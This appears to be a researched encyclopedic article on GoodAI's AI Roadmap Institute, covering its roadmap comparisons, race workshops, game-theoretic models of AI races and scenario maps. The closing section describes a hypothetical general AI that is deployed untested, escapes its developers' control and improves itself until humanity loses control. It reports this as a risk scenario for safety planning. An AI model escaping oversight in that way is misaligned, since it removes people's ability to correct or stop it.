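# The AI Roadmap Institute: GoodAI's project to compare paths to general AI and study the AI race

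## Who founded the institute, who ran it and how long it was active

The AI Roadmap Institute was a small initiative set up in 2016–17 by the Prague company GoodAI. Its purpose was to collect different research groups' plans for building general artificial intelligence, put them into a common form and compare them. GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa, started it, and Jan Feyereisl, a GoodAI scientist, ran it as executive director. During 2017 it also began studying the risk that developers racing to build general AI would neglect safety. It produced a short sample comparison, a blog, several talks and workshops, and diagrams of how an AI race could unfold. It also helped GoodAI design a prize competition on avoiding such a race. The last publication under its heading dates from September 2018.

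General AI, or AGI, is an AI system able to learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI handles one task or a limited set of them. *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, the 2016 position paper in which Rosa and Feyereisl proposed the institute, describes it as AI that solves very specific problems well. In a Radio Prague interview, *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1*, Rosa gave self-driving cars, face recognition, insurers' software and the chatbots of the time as examples. He said such a system cannot apply what it knows to another field or learn gradually, building one skill on another. GoodAI saw gradual learning as the way to general AI. It planned to hard-code as few skills as possible and have its AI learn the rest in a simulated "School for AI", where easy tasks would prepare it for harder ones.

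A roadmap here is an ordered plan or diagram of steps. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page divides roadmaps into two categories, one of which is research and development roadmaps, which concern how to reach general AI. The company's own roadmap, described in GoodAI's *Roadmap*, lists the skills an AI would need to acquire on the way to human-level intelligence. The order matters because later skills build on earlier ones. Each skill is an open research problem that a separate group could take on. A second layer of the map shows known and proposed solutions, with branches where a problem has several.

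The other category, "Safety/Futuristic", covers how to keep humanity safe and what happens in the years after general AI arrives. GoodAI was also drafting a roadmap of this kind. In *GoodAI One Year Later*, Rosa (2016) described a "futuristic roadmap" about society, ethics, politics and the economy that set out steps towards a future the company wanted and the risks along the way. The institute's later diagrams of an AI race belong to this category too, but they trace where various decisions could lead, including to outcomes nobody would aim for.

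### GoodAI and its mission

GoodAI began in January 2014 as a project inside Keen Software House, the video game studio that Rosa had founded in Prague. Rosa announced it on 7 July 2015. Its funding came from games, mainly *Space Engineers*, which had sold more than 2.4 million copies by the time Rosa published the blog post *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge* (2018). Rosa put in $10 million at the start, kept adding to it, and said in the 2016 review that he was prepared to keep at least that much in reserve.

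GoodAI had a single patron and no outside investors, so it could spend time on projects with no foreseeable product. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), Rosa called it a "luxury" to do basic research without having to deliver a product within a year or two. By then, he said, the company had 30 researchers. It had spent most of the previous year on its research roadmap, which had started almost as a side project. Rosa had come to think that the whole field lacked such overviews, and that view led to the institute.

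In August 2016, GoodAI's stated mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe. The mission on its home page today adds the word "safe" and keeps "as fast as possible". The earlier omission may not mean much, since one of the company's four working groups was already an AI Safety team, whose tasks included creating an alliance of researchers committed to safe development. Rosa also told AI Business that the few companies working on general AI had a chance to cooperate, and that cooperation "always wins out over competition".

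Still, GoodAI was an unusual sponsor for work on the dangers of rushing, since it was itself trying to develop general AI quickly. The institute's events reflected both aims. In May 2017 it gave a talk at a Berlin conference on how to get to general AI fast. Less than three weeks later it held a workshop in Prague on how to keep developers from putting fast deployment before safety.

### The founding dates

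Accounts of when the institute began differ by several months. In July 2016, Rosa told AI Business that GoodAI would found it within two to three months. In the August review, he wrote that GoodAI was "entertaining the idea" of an independent institute, but in the next paragraph he described the institute in the present tense as a new initiative. GoodAI's later company history lists the institute under August 2016, as part of that review.

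Rosa then presented it at a robo-philosophy conference in 2016, in much the same words as in the review. He promised a single visual summary of the field, constantly updated and open to contributions from any researcher. Rosa and Feyereisl wrote in their position paper that they were "founding and starting" the institute, but in their reference list they still described it as "to be launched". They gave 8 October 2016 as the date they consulted its web page.

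GoodAI's *Events* page for the institute gives the most definite founding date, with an entry for 8 December 2016 that reads "AI Roadmap Institute is founded". This happened at a machine intelligence workshop in Barcelona, part of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), a major machine learning conference. The day is probably wrong, because the workshop's organisers, in MAIN@NIPS's *Machine Intelligence Workshop @ NIPS 2016* (2016), dated the workshop to Friday 9 December. Rosa (2016) gave the same date in *December 5*, a post inviting anyone interested in the institute to a party after the workshop. January 2017 is also given as the date of Rosa's public announcement.

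None of these accounts mentions a registration, a charter or a separate budget. The dates are therefore those of announcements, and the evidence does not allow a founding date much more exact than 2016–17. The best single date is 9 December 2016, when the team introduced the institute to other researchers as already existing.

### Staff, advisers and the claim to independence

GoodAI lists seven people as the institute's team:

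- Marek Rosa, founder of the institute and chief executive and chief technology officer of GoodAI
- Jan Feyereisl, executive director of the institute and senior research scientist at GoodAI
- Martin Poliak, senior research scientist at GoodAI
- Simon Andersson, senior research scientist
- Olga Afanasjeva, chief operating officer of GoodAI
- Marek Havrda, strategy adviser at GoodAI
- Will Millership, PR manager at GoodAI

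Andersson's entry is the only one that doesn't name GoodAI, but the company introduced Andersson on its blog in February 2017 as one of its senior research scientists, so all seven worked for GoodAI.

Five outsiders appear beside them as "collaborators and advisors". José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València had written a book on how to evaluate natural and artificial intelligence. Brenden Lake, a data science fellow at New York University, was the lead author of a paper that Rosa and Feyereisl had cited as one of the few overviews of the kind they wanted to encourage. The others were Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, Ryota Kanai, founder of the company Araya, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. Their work for the institute is mostly unclear, though Hernández-Orallo wrote a guest post for its blog and Araya joined the institute for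 a workshop in Tokyo. All five except Lake also sat on the advisory board of the General AI Challenge, GoodAI's series of prize competitions.

GoodAI nonetheless presented the institute as a separate body. Rosa's 2016 plan was for an "independent institute". *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), a report on the Prague race workshop, also calls the institute "independent", and GoodAI introduced the report on its blog as joint work with "our partner organization". The institute had some outward signs of being separate, including its own blog and website.

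The report gives reason to doubt that the institute was "independent". Four of the people at the workshop were on the institute's team, but the report lists three of them, Afanasjeva, Havrda and Poliak, only as GoodAI staff. Only Feyereisl is listed under both GoodAI and the institute. The workshop took place at GoodAI's head office, and GoodAI had drawn one of the report's two diagrams beforehand. In staffing, the institute was a GoodAI project with outside advisers, so "independent" can at most have meant that it was open to roadmaps and contributors from elsewhere.

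This matters most for the comparison of research roadmaps, because GoodAI had a roadmap of its own. Rosa planned to describe everybody's roadmaps in the terminology of GoodAI's framework, the document that set out the company's view of intelligence. However fair the staff were, one competitor would have set the terms for comparing all of them. GoodAI was also an interested party in the AI race. Afanasjeva and colleagues hoped, reasonably, that open discussion of the problem would reduce "regulation over-shooting" and political control that could hinder research, but this would also benefit developers such as GoodAI.

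### What the institute did, and when it stopped

The timeline below combines the institute's events with posts that GoodAI listed on its blog. It includes some work from the same effort that GoodAI published under its own name.

| Date | Event or publication |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2016 | GoodAI publishes the first version of its framework and research roadmap |
| 9 December 2016 | The team introduces the institute at NIPS in Barcelona |
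| 2 February 2017 | Andersson publishes an overview of open problems in AI |
| 19 February 2017 | Hernández-Orallo's guest post for the institute's blog, "Back to the core of intelligence" |
| 7 March 2017 | Workshop with Araya in Tokyo on theories of consciousness and the path to general AI |
| 20 April 2017 | Workshop at the ML Prague conference to introduce the institute's first outcomes |
| 10 May 2017 | Talk on roadmapping at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin |
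| 28 or 29 May 2017 | Workshop on the AI race at GoodAI's head office in Prague |
| 6 September 2017 | *Avoiding the Precipice* first appears on GoodAI's blog; a second posting follows on 2 November |
| About October 2017 | Report on a second race workshop, in Tokyo, with 14 participants |
| 18 January 2018 | GoodAI launches the competition round "Solving the AI Race" |
| 28 September 2018 | GoodAI publishes an article to accompany a scenario map of the AI race |

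The events page lists the Prague workshop on 28 May, but Afanasjeva and colleagues, who attended, give the date as 29 May. The page also lists the Barcelona workshop a day early, so its other dates may be off by a day too.

Nearly all the events fall within six months. The events page stops with the Prague workshop in May 2017 and omits the second race workshop. GoodAI's *Proposals* page lists only three of the institute's publications: Hernández-Orallo's post, the report from Tokyo and the article of September 2018. It omits *Avoiding the Precipice*, the fullest account of the institute's work on the race. Both pages seem to have been updated irregularly, so the last entry on either may not show when the institute stopped work.

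GoodAI gave the institute less credit over time. In November 2017 Afanasjeva and colleagues named the institute as the organiser of the Prague workshop and promised that it would hold more workshops, identify further actors in the race and publish more roadmaps. GoodAI named itself as host of the Tokyo workshop. When Rosa launched the competition round in January 2018, he thanked an external advisory board for helping to create it and mentioned the institute only in a list of links at the end of the post. GoodAI's later article, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), does not name the institute in its text, although the company lists it among the institute's publications.

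The institute was visibly active under its own name for about a year, from December 2016 to November 2017, and GoodAI continued similar work until the following autumn. No closure notice has been found. The closest thing to one is in GoodAI's *About*, which lists founding the institute among the things the company did "in the past", along with the General AI Challenge and a later grants programme. Most likely nobody closed it, and the same people carried on with related work as GoodAI staff.

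### GoodAI after the institute

The policy work continued. In August 2018 the company hosted a large conference in Prague on human-level AI, and Rosa (2018) thanked "my team at GoodAI" for organising it, naming Afanasjeva, Millership and Havrda among others. GoodAI tried out a survey of public opinion on general AI there, which it planned to run worldwide. Over the following months GoodAI published posts on AI governance, on an ethical framework for a society with AI and on whether machines could learn virtues. The governance post came out of a workshop with Frank and Virginia Dignum, two academics from the challenge's advisory board.

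Havrda, formerly the strategy adviser, became GoodAI's director of AI policy and social impact. In that role he chaired a subcommittee on gradual economic and social change at the World Government Summit in early 2019. In March 2020 he presented a plan for practical AI at the first meeting of an OECD expert network, where GoodAI represented the Czech Republic. In May 2019 GoodAI reported the launch of prg.ai, an initiative to make Prague a European centre for AI. GoodAI could have done much of this work through the institute but did not.

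From 2019, GoodAI's main line of research was its "Badger" architecture, an agent made up of many smaller agents that share the same policy. The company kept writing roadmaps for its own purposes but no longer compared the plans of rival laboratories. Its 2021/22 roadmap connects its research with that of the outside groups it was funding through grants.

GoodAI's current work is very different from the institute's. The company builds agents on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and gives them long-term memory so that they can keep learning from experience. It put such agents into a game, *AI People*, which it closed to players indefinitely in April 2025. Its most prominent project is now a system of drones that fly indoors without a pilot or satellite navigation. Four engineers built the first two prototypes in four months, according to *Prometheus* (2025), GoodAI's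 post announcing that it was spinning the project out as GoodAI Swarm Robotics. The company finished a second version in June and began looking for fire brigades, inspection firms and others to test it (GoodAI, 2026). It puts rescue and industrial uses first, but says on the project's page, also titled *Prometheus*, that it is open to defence work in line with European security and democratic values.

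Rosa divides his time between these autonomous agents and games, mainly *Space Engineers 2*, whose new features he was announcing in April 2026. GoodAI still occasionally publishes essays on the long-term future on its blog. "The Society of AI Persons", the latest, from August 2026, is about humans and AIs evolving together.

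## Comparing research roadmaps to general AI

By 2016 several research groups had published ideas about how to reach general AI, but they described them in different terms, so readers could not easily tell where two plans agreed or which group had got further. Rosa and Feyereisl blamed this on researchers specialising in narrow problems and rarely looking at the field as a whole. Their position paper proposed both the institute and a method for writing roadmaps.

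### An earlier attempt

Adams, Arel and colleagues had made the same complaint in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought the greatest obstacle, apart from technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. Their article grew out of an October 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, where the participants wanted to draw a roadmap but found they had neither a clear starting point nor an agreed destination.

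They settled for a map that showed milestones but no routes between them. One axis followed the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. They placed test scenarios on this grid as milestones, including learning to play unfamiliar video games and the "Wozniak test", in which a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. The end point was an AI that could be taught to do most of the jobs people are paid for.

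Adams and colleagues deliberately left the abilities on their map unordered, because any fixed order would have favoured some groups over others. Some wanted to start with perception and movement and add language later, while groups working with formal logic preferred the reverse. The organisers were still disappointed. Only 13 experts took part, and they tended to argue for roadmaps that suited their own research, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) by Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019). The institute would face the same difficulty, complicated further because GoodAI's method did put skills in order.

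### Skills, tasks and milestones

The method starts from the view that intelligence is a search for solutions. In the position paper, a skill is an agent's ability to complete a task, and a task is a problem in some environment. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), the company's longer statement of its views, defines a skill more broadly, as any assumption about a problem that narrows the search for a solution. Detecting an edge in an image and using language are both skills in this sense.

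To draw up a roadmap, researchers first list the tasks that the agent should be able to complete. They then find the ones it fails. Each failure, or group of failures, gives them a research problem, which Rosa and Feyereisl also call a milestone. Suppose that an agent cannot find its way out of a maze. The researchers can solve the problem in three ways:

1. They change the agent's architecture, meaning its internal design, so that it can complete the task straight away. For instance, they program in a path-finding routine. The agent has a new built-in skill.
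2. They change the architecture so that the agent can learn to complete the task, perhaps by giving it a better memory. It has gained an ability to learn.
3. They leave the architecture alone and change the curriculum, the series of tasks on which the agent trains. After practising on easier mazes, it learns to solve the hard one.

GoodAI divided its research roadmap in two. The architecture roadmap covers the agent's design and the skills programmers must build in. The curriculum roadmap covers the skills the agent must learn and how it should acquire them. Both are partially ordered, meaning some skills have to come before others, but not every pair has a fixed order.

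Ordering skills is meant to make the search smaller. In the framework, Rosa and Feyereisl imagine a newborn child who has to get to the airport. The child has almost no chance of finding out how by trial and error, but would have a much better chance after learning to crawl, walk and open doors. But they also saw that a child who can walk will walk every time, and so may never discover a better way of travelling, such as flying. An AI that learns gradually could get stuck with mediocre solutions for the same reason.

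In December 2015 GoodAI published a preview of its own roadmap and promised the full document within weeks, but the first public version came out only in November 2016. In the announcement, *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review* (Rosa, 2016), Rosa called it early-stage work and asked for comments. The accompanying framework divides the AI's development into stages. At first the AI has only its built-in skills. A teacher then trains it in simple, general skills, correcting its errors, and introduces a basic language. Later the teacher can give instructions in words, and the AI explores more on its own. In the final stage it reaches human level and keeps improving itself.

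### Translating other groups' plans

The institute was to restate each group's plan in terms that did not depend on a particular architecture. A group training neural networks and a group writing logical rules could then both state which skills their systems needed and how to test for them. The staff could compare the plans and mark where they called for the same skill, where they diverged, and which stages nobody had a solution for. The map would list proposed solutions and existing implementations next to each problem, with links to the research.

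Rosa and Feyereisl wanted readers with little technical knowledge to understand the overall picture. In the framework, they said the institute would publish its first comparison in the first quarter of 2017 and then begin adding more roadmaps with outside help.

The founders' shared vocabulary was GoodAI's own and could bias a comparison, although they called it "architecture-agnostic". For example, a group whose program plays chess at a high level would mark chess as solved, but GoodAI would not, because it required a proper solution to build on skills the agent had already learned. Translating that group's roadmap into GoodAI's terms would therefore have made the group's progress look smaller.

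Rosa and Feyereisl recognised some of this. They described the representation based on their framework as one of many possible ones, and gave the institute the job of finding the best. They also warned that an outside researcher might need a copy of GoodAI's current AI to work on one of its open problems, because the solution had to fit what that AI had already learned. Without a common way of representing solutions, the results might be impossible to compare or combine.

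### The sample comparison: School for AI and CommAI-env

The position paper has one example of the analysis that the institute was supposed to carry out daily. In a short appendix, Rosa and Feyereisl compared two environments for training AI: GoodAI's own School for AI and CommAI-env, from Facebook's AI research laboratory.

School for AI, which Rosa released on 1 December 2016, was an addition to Brain Simulator, GoodAI's software for building AI systems. It let researchers train an AI on a series of learning tasks and measure how well it did (Rosa, 2016, *GoodAI Releases School for AI*). The tasks took place in a simulated visual world with simplified physics. The software sent the AI information about what happened in that world and sent the AI's actions back. According to GoodAI's documentation, *School for AI*, the simulation paused if the AI failed a task.

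CommAI-env came from *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015). The paper describes a learner that receives a stream of bits, which it has to learn to read as text, and replies in the same way. A scripted teacher sets tasks and gives rewards. At first the learner earns a reward for repeating a command such as "I move". Later it has to carry out orders in a simple world of cells, walls and objects, which it knows only through written descriptions. To find an apple, for example, it must keep moving and looking until one appears in the description.

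Rosa and Feyereisl found that the two environments had the same goal and a similar method. Both started with tasks that people find trivial and made them gradually harder. The environments differed mainly in what the learner could perceive. School for AI offered more direct support for grounding, which means connecting words to what the senses perceive, such as "apple" to the look of an apple, and not just to other words. Rosa and Feyereisl wrote that the two approaches complemented each other because how much grounding an AI needs to understand language was still an open question. In the framework, however, they described the Facebook environment as similar to School for AI but "significantly more limited".

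Mikolov and colleagues had already conceded that a focus on language might hold back skills that people learn by observing the world. They replied that the same stream of bits could carry images if necessary, without redesigning the system. They had chosen text partly because video would have required far more computing and preparation and made related tasks harder to control.

The appendix is weaker on the order and difficulty of tasks. Rosa and Feyereisl wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet discussed these problems for CommAI-env, but the 2015 paper, which they cite, discusses order. Mikolov and colleagues grouped tasks into levels, with skills from earlier levels needed in later ones. They saw no need for a strict order within a level, because they doubted that anyone could rank tasks by difficulty without considering a particular learner. The learner could repeat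 the tasks and find its own best path. The sample comparison therefore missed a disagreement between the two plans of the kind the institute was meant to find.

GoodAI also suspected that difficulty would be harder to judge in text than in images. Visual patterns progress naturally from simple to complex, whereas a learner that knows only language could represent the world in many different ways. The Facebook group soon published a partial answer in *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017), which described a set of text tasks graded with the help of formal language theory. This theory classifies patterns by what a machine needs in order to recognise them. In the easiest tasks, the learner checks whether a string consists of one short pattern repeated. If the instruction contains "or", it has to remember several patterns. With "and", it must also check that every listed pattern occurs,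 and with "not", that a forbidden one is absent. Longer patterns require more memory. The scale works for strings of letters but gives little help in comparing the difficulty of, say, a conversation and a story. Rosa, Feyereisl and Poliak are among the people thanked for feedback, so the two groups were in contact.

The appendix compares two training environments but not the wider plans behind them. It doesn't sort their skills into built-in and learned ones or list milestones side by side. GoodAI's framework and the 2015 paper contain enough material to begin that comparison. Both groups wanted to teach language early and expected explicit rewards to become rarer and eventually stop. Mikolov and colleagues wanted the machine to start as a blank slate, while GoodAI planned to program in some very general skills. Both plans left uncertain how the learner would behave once the rewards ended.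 Rosa and Feyereisl admitted that nothing guaranteed that an AI would go on behaving as expected, and the Facebook group hoped that habits such as curiosity would by then keep the learner going.

### What the institute published

In February 2017, *Unsolved Problems in AI* (Andersson, 2017) gave a short overview of the field's greatest challenges and the state of the art, under the institute's theme of "open research questions". It covered the part of the promised map concerned with unsolved problems, but did not survey rival plans. Later that month came a guest post, *Back to the core of intelligence … to really move to the future* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017). Hernández-Orallo specialised in measuring intelligence, an expertise the institute needed. Skills such as understanding speech or playing games were easy enough to test individually, but Rosa and Feyereisl had acknowledged that it was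 unclear how to evaluate a general AI as a whole. Without such a measure, the institute could compare groups' plans but not their progress.

No version of the constantly updated visual summary that Rosa promised has been found. A post titled "Roadmap Comparison at GoodAI" shows that the company took up the subject, and the institute may have presented a first comparison at the April 2017 workshop on its first outcomes, but GoodAI lists neither among the institute's publications. The only comparison available in full is the appendix to the position paper, written before the institute had properly started.

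If a fuller comparison appeared, it did not become well known. In their 2019 review, Gruetzemacher and Paradice knew of only two maps or roadmaps to human-level AI, one from the 2009 workshop and one from the Facebook group. They mentioned neither GoodAI nor the institute, although they discussed at length a paper by Brenden Lake, one of the institute's advisers. They also proposed a public wiki describing all known designs for human-level AI, which could serve as the basis for a map and was close to what the institute had promised.

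The project may have stalled partly because there were few roadmaps to compare and the staff had no agreed measure of how hard a task was. A simpler list can be kept up to date. In *road to agi*, maraoz has maintained a public checklist of milestones since at least 2022, taking suggestions by email, and ticked off eleven more in November 2026. But a checklist doesn't reconcile different groups' ideas about the route to general AI, which was the hard part of the institute's plan.

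### Language-centred learning since 2016

GoodAI's doubts about learning from language have proved only partly justified. Large language models acquired a wide range of abilities mainly from huge amounts of text, without first training in a simulated visual world, and GoodAI now builds its own agents on them. So an AI needs much less sensory grounding than a supporter of School for AI might have expected, although many current models are also trained on images. The Facebook plan was only partly right, too, because Mikolov and colleagues expected a machine to learn from large amounts of text only after a teacher had taught it to read, step by step. The worry about measuring difficulty has held up better, since researchers still disagree about which tests show general ability and which reward narrow preparation. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (Hernández-Orallo and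 Steffen, 2025), the institute's former adviser calls measurement the main scientific tool for understanding intelligence. He defines intelligence, after the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, as what solves all solvable problems. By that definition, progress depends on the range of problems a system can solve, not on the order in which it learned to solve them.

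## The race workshops and the scenario maps

While the comparison of research roadmaps stalled, the institute began using its diagrams to work out what could happen if several developers tried to reach general AI first. In their report on the Prague workshop, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that safety work could stop being a priority once a race began, drawing on a mathematical model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

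### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

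A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

The model also varies what the teams know. Each team may know no team's capability (not even its own), only its own, or every team's. For each case, Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

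With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, each team has an even chance of winning if neither knows anything about capabilities. A team that lowers its safety from 1 by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But it would have won half the time without doing so, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team lowers its safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

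Suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, its score would drop below 1.1, and its rival could win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% risk of disaster. Averaged over all pairs of capabilities, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%. If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk is 1/3, or about 33%.

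With µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

As expected, less enmity makes the race safer and a third team makes it more dangerous. Less obviously, in every row the danger rises as the teams know more. But when µ and enmity are both low, a race in which every team's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. The race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own.

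This result was awkward for an institute that wanted developers to be open about their plans. Afanasjeva and colleagues acknowledged it only briefly, noting that some intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI development less safe.

Later work partly restores the case for openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead only improves a team's odds, by an amount they call decisiveness. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high enough that even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In a plain-language summary, *Information in risky technology races*, they pointed out that leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model.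 Openness therefore looks reasonable while the route to general AI is uncertain, and riskier when teams are close to building it.

### Prague: two ways to draw a race

Six people met in Prague on 29 May 2017, and all six signed the report. Four were from GoodAI. The other two were Martin Holec of Masaryk University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Armstrong and colleagues had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussing their model.

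There are two kinds of scenario map. The first covers the period before anyone has general AI and follows a timeline down the page. Shapes and colours distinguish states of affairs, actors, actions and risk factors, and each item sits beside the state it affects most. The second works like a decision tree and starts when an imaginary company, C1, builds the first general AI. Each node is a state of affairs, and each link is a decision by a company, a government, a rogue actor or someone else. Traffic-light colours mark the outcomes.

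The group soon had trouble choosing a timescale. A map for the next few years looks very different from one for the next century, yet near-term events affect the long term. They suggested working with probabilities instead, for example a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. Actors' beliefs about timing also matter. Repeated false alarms could wear down trust between developers, safety researchers and investors, so that nobody would take the risk seriously when a rogue developer was about to deploy an unsafe system.

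A map also depends on whose viewpoint it takes. The C1 diagram covers mainly the leading company's dilemmas, but a government or a company in second place would face different choices. The group listed possible actors and suggested mapping the same problem from several viewpoints.

They proposed that companies begin by training talent together or working with safety researchers on matters of little commercial value, then move on to harder issues once they trusted each other. New members could join alliances gradually. Developers who disagreed about when general AI would arrive could still work together on existing problems, such as understanding how an AI reaches its decisions, because they all needed solutions now.

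The most original proposal was an "AI safety helpline" that would let any developer get help from safety researchers without giving a name or revealing the project. This fits the 2013 model well, because it spreads knowledge about safety without telling rivals who is ahead. It could also reach secretive developers who would never join an alliance. However, nobody could check whether an anonymous caller had followed the advice, and developers would still have an incentive to skip slow precautions.

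### Tokyo: three paths and a list of doubts

The second workshop took place at Araya's office in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. It brought together a much wider group than the first, because many participants were in town for a conference the day before. The programme in the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* lists a conference session on avoiding an AI arms race. Eight of the fourteen workshop participants had spoken at the conference or helped to organise it.

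The fourteen included Jaan Tallinn of CSER and the Future of Life Institute, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Dwango AI Laboratory, and Shahar Avin of CSER, who was adapting the video game *Civilization 5* to include superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Ó hÉigeartaigh came again. Nobody represented a government, an army or one of the largest AI companies, although the group expected armies and big companies to be involved in any race. Rosa (2017) announced the resulting report on 4 December in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*.

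In that report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership widened the subject from general AI to transformative AI, which could also be a powerful specialised system. They also added a worry that the Prague report had barely raised: even a safe AI might benefit only a select few. Their diagram shows three paths that development could take:

- **Transformative AGI.** A general AI changes society swiftly and dramatically. This is probably a winner-takes-all race, which one actor finishes years ahead of everyone else.
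- **Swiss Army knife AGI.** A general system consists of many narrow AIs, like the blades of a penknife. Different actors may control different components, which would keep power more balanced.
- **Narrow AI.** Companies race to build the best systems for particular tasks, and their progress gives no sign that general AI is near.

For comparison, they cited the British Empire, which used a technological lead to gain control of about a quarter of the world's land and population by 1900. They cited the early space race as the opposite case, in which two rivals developed competing technology side by side.

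The group paired its assumptions about AI with counter-assumptions, so that planners could ask what would still work if they were wrong. These are the main pairs:

| Assumption | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|
| In 2017, companies are in an incremental race for narrow AI and for talent | They are already racing towards general AI |
| At some point, "possibly 15 years" away, a widely recognised winner-takes-all race begins | The race stays incremental, or a shortage of resources stops anyone from winning outright |
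| General AI will take a large, well-funded project | A few key insights from small groups could be critical |
| It will need large datasets | It will learn from a few examples, as people do |
| AI that improves itself will do so steadily or with diminishing returns | Beyond some point its progress will speed up into an "intelligence explosion" |

The exercise was more candid than the Prague report, which had stated flatly that being first would be decisive. But the group did not assign probabilities to the pairs or work out what anyone should do differently under each, so the list did little to narrow the disagreement it recorded.

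### Avoiding the race or managing it

The Prague report was about how to avoid a race. By the end of the Tokyo workshop, the organisers no longer thought avoiding a race was the right aim. Rosa and colleagues wrote that they wanted to guide or manage the race and reduce its dangers, and that the coming prize round needed a better title than "AI Race Avoidance".

They argued that competition is natural, helps people focus and brings the best solutions to the top. They also said that too much compromise could produce an agreement too weak to satisfy anyone, and that media alarm could lead to needlessly strict regulation. Developers who found the rules unacceptable might ignore them, much as a ban on alcohol or gambling drives it underground.

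The argument from competition is the weakest. Competition usually works well because a company that makes a bad product suffers most of the loss. In the 2013 model, a disaster harms every team, and competition itself leads teams to take fewer precautions.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much this could matter, using a model in which three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research. Gan assumed that racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power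 on safety, without limiting its speed, reduces the risk to about 54%, while slowing down together reduces it to about 4%. These results illustrate a model and are not forecasts, but they suggest that managing the race without slowing it could leave most of the danger.

A race may not be inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), dispute the common view that each side's best choice is to race, whatever the other does. They argue that racing raises the risks for everyone, that its rewards may be smaller than people think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can each pause or speed up at any time, predicts that they will keep racing if the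 danger is low. Whether competitors race therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe AI is.

The Tokyo group also asked how anyone could guarantee a safe future if some developers refused to cooperate. The worry is reasonable, because in Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less. This is a reason for rules that bind everyone, but the group was wary of such rules.

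The two aims overlapped more than the change of wording suggests. Rosa and colleagues still wanted to prevent a winner-takes-all outcome, and they wrote that it had to be "okay to come second". In the terms of the 2013 model, this means reducing enmity, which weakens the incentive to race. They also suggested that developers agree on rules while imagining that somebody else would reach general AI first, since a company that expects to lose has good reason to want the winner to share.

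### The map of company C1

In September 2018 GoodAI published a larger map that again followed the imaginary company C1. It has three scenarios.

**C1 deploys a dangerous AI.** C1 builds general AI before its rivals. Anxious about losing its lead, it deploys the system without testing it properly and loses control. If the AI improves itself faster than its developers can respond, humanity no longer controls its own future. The result could be doomsday, or a form of coexistence in which some people merge with the AI and others are left behind. If the AI improves more slowly, people have time to react. The groups whose lives it disrupts demand action, and C1 joins a safety consortium that regains control. Developers can then rebuild a safe general AI in the open.

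**Developers take safety seriously but compete for power.** They do a lot of safety work but keep most research private, and their alliances are little more than public relations. They then either collaborate or work in secret. If they collaborate, they start with minor safety issues and eventually form "United AI", a global organisation modelled on the United Nations whose members work together on algorithms and safety. This probably leads to a powerful and safe AI.

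If they work in secret, several general AIs may appear at about the same time, perhaps after a leak. Their owners either fight for total control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 instead keeps a monopoly, it can conquer the world, share the benefits, keep them for itself, or quietly leave Earth to explore the universe.

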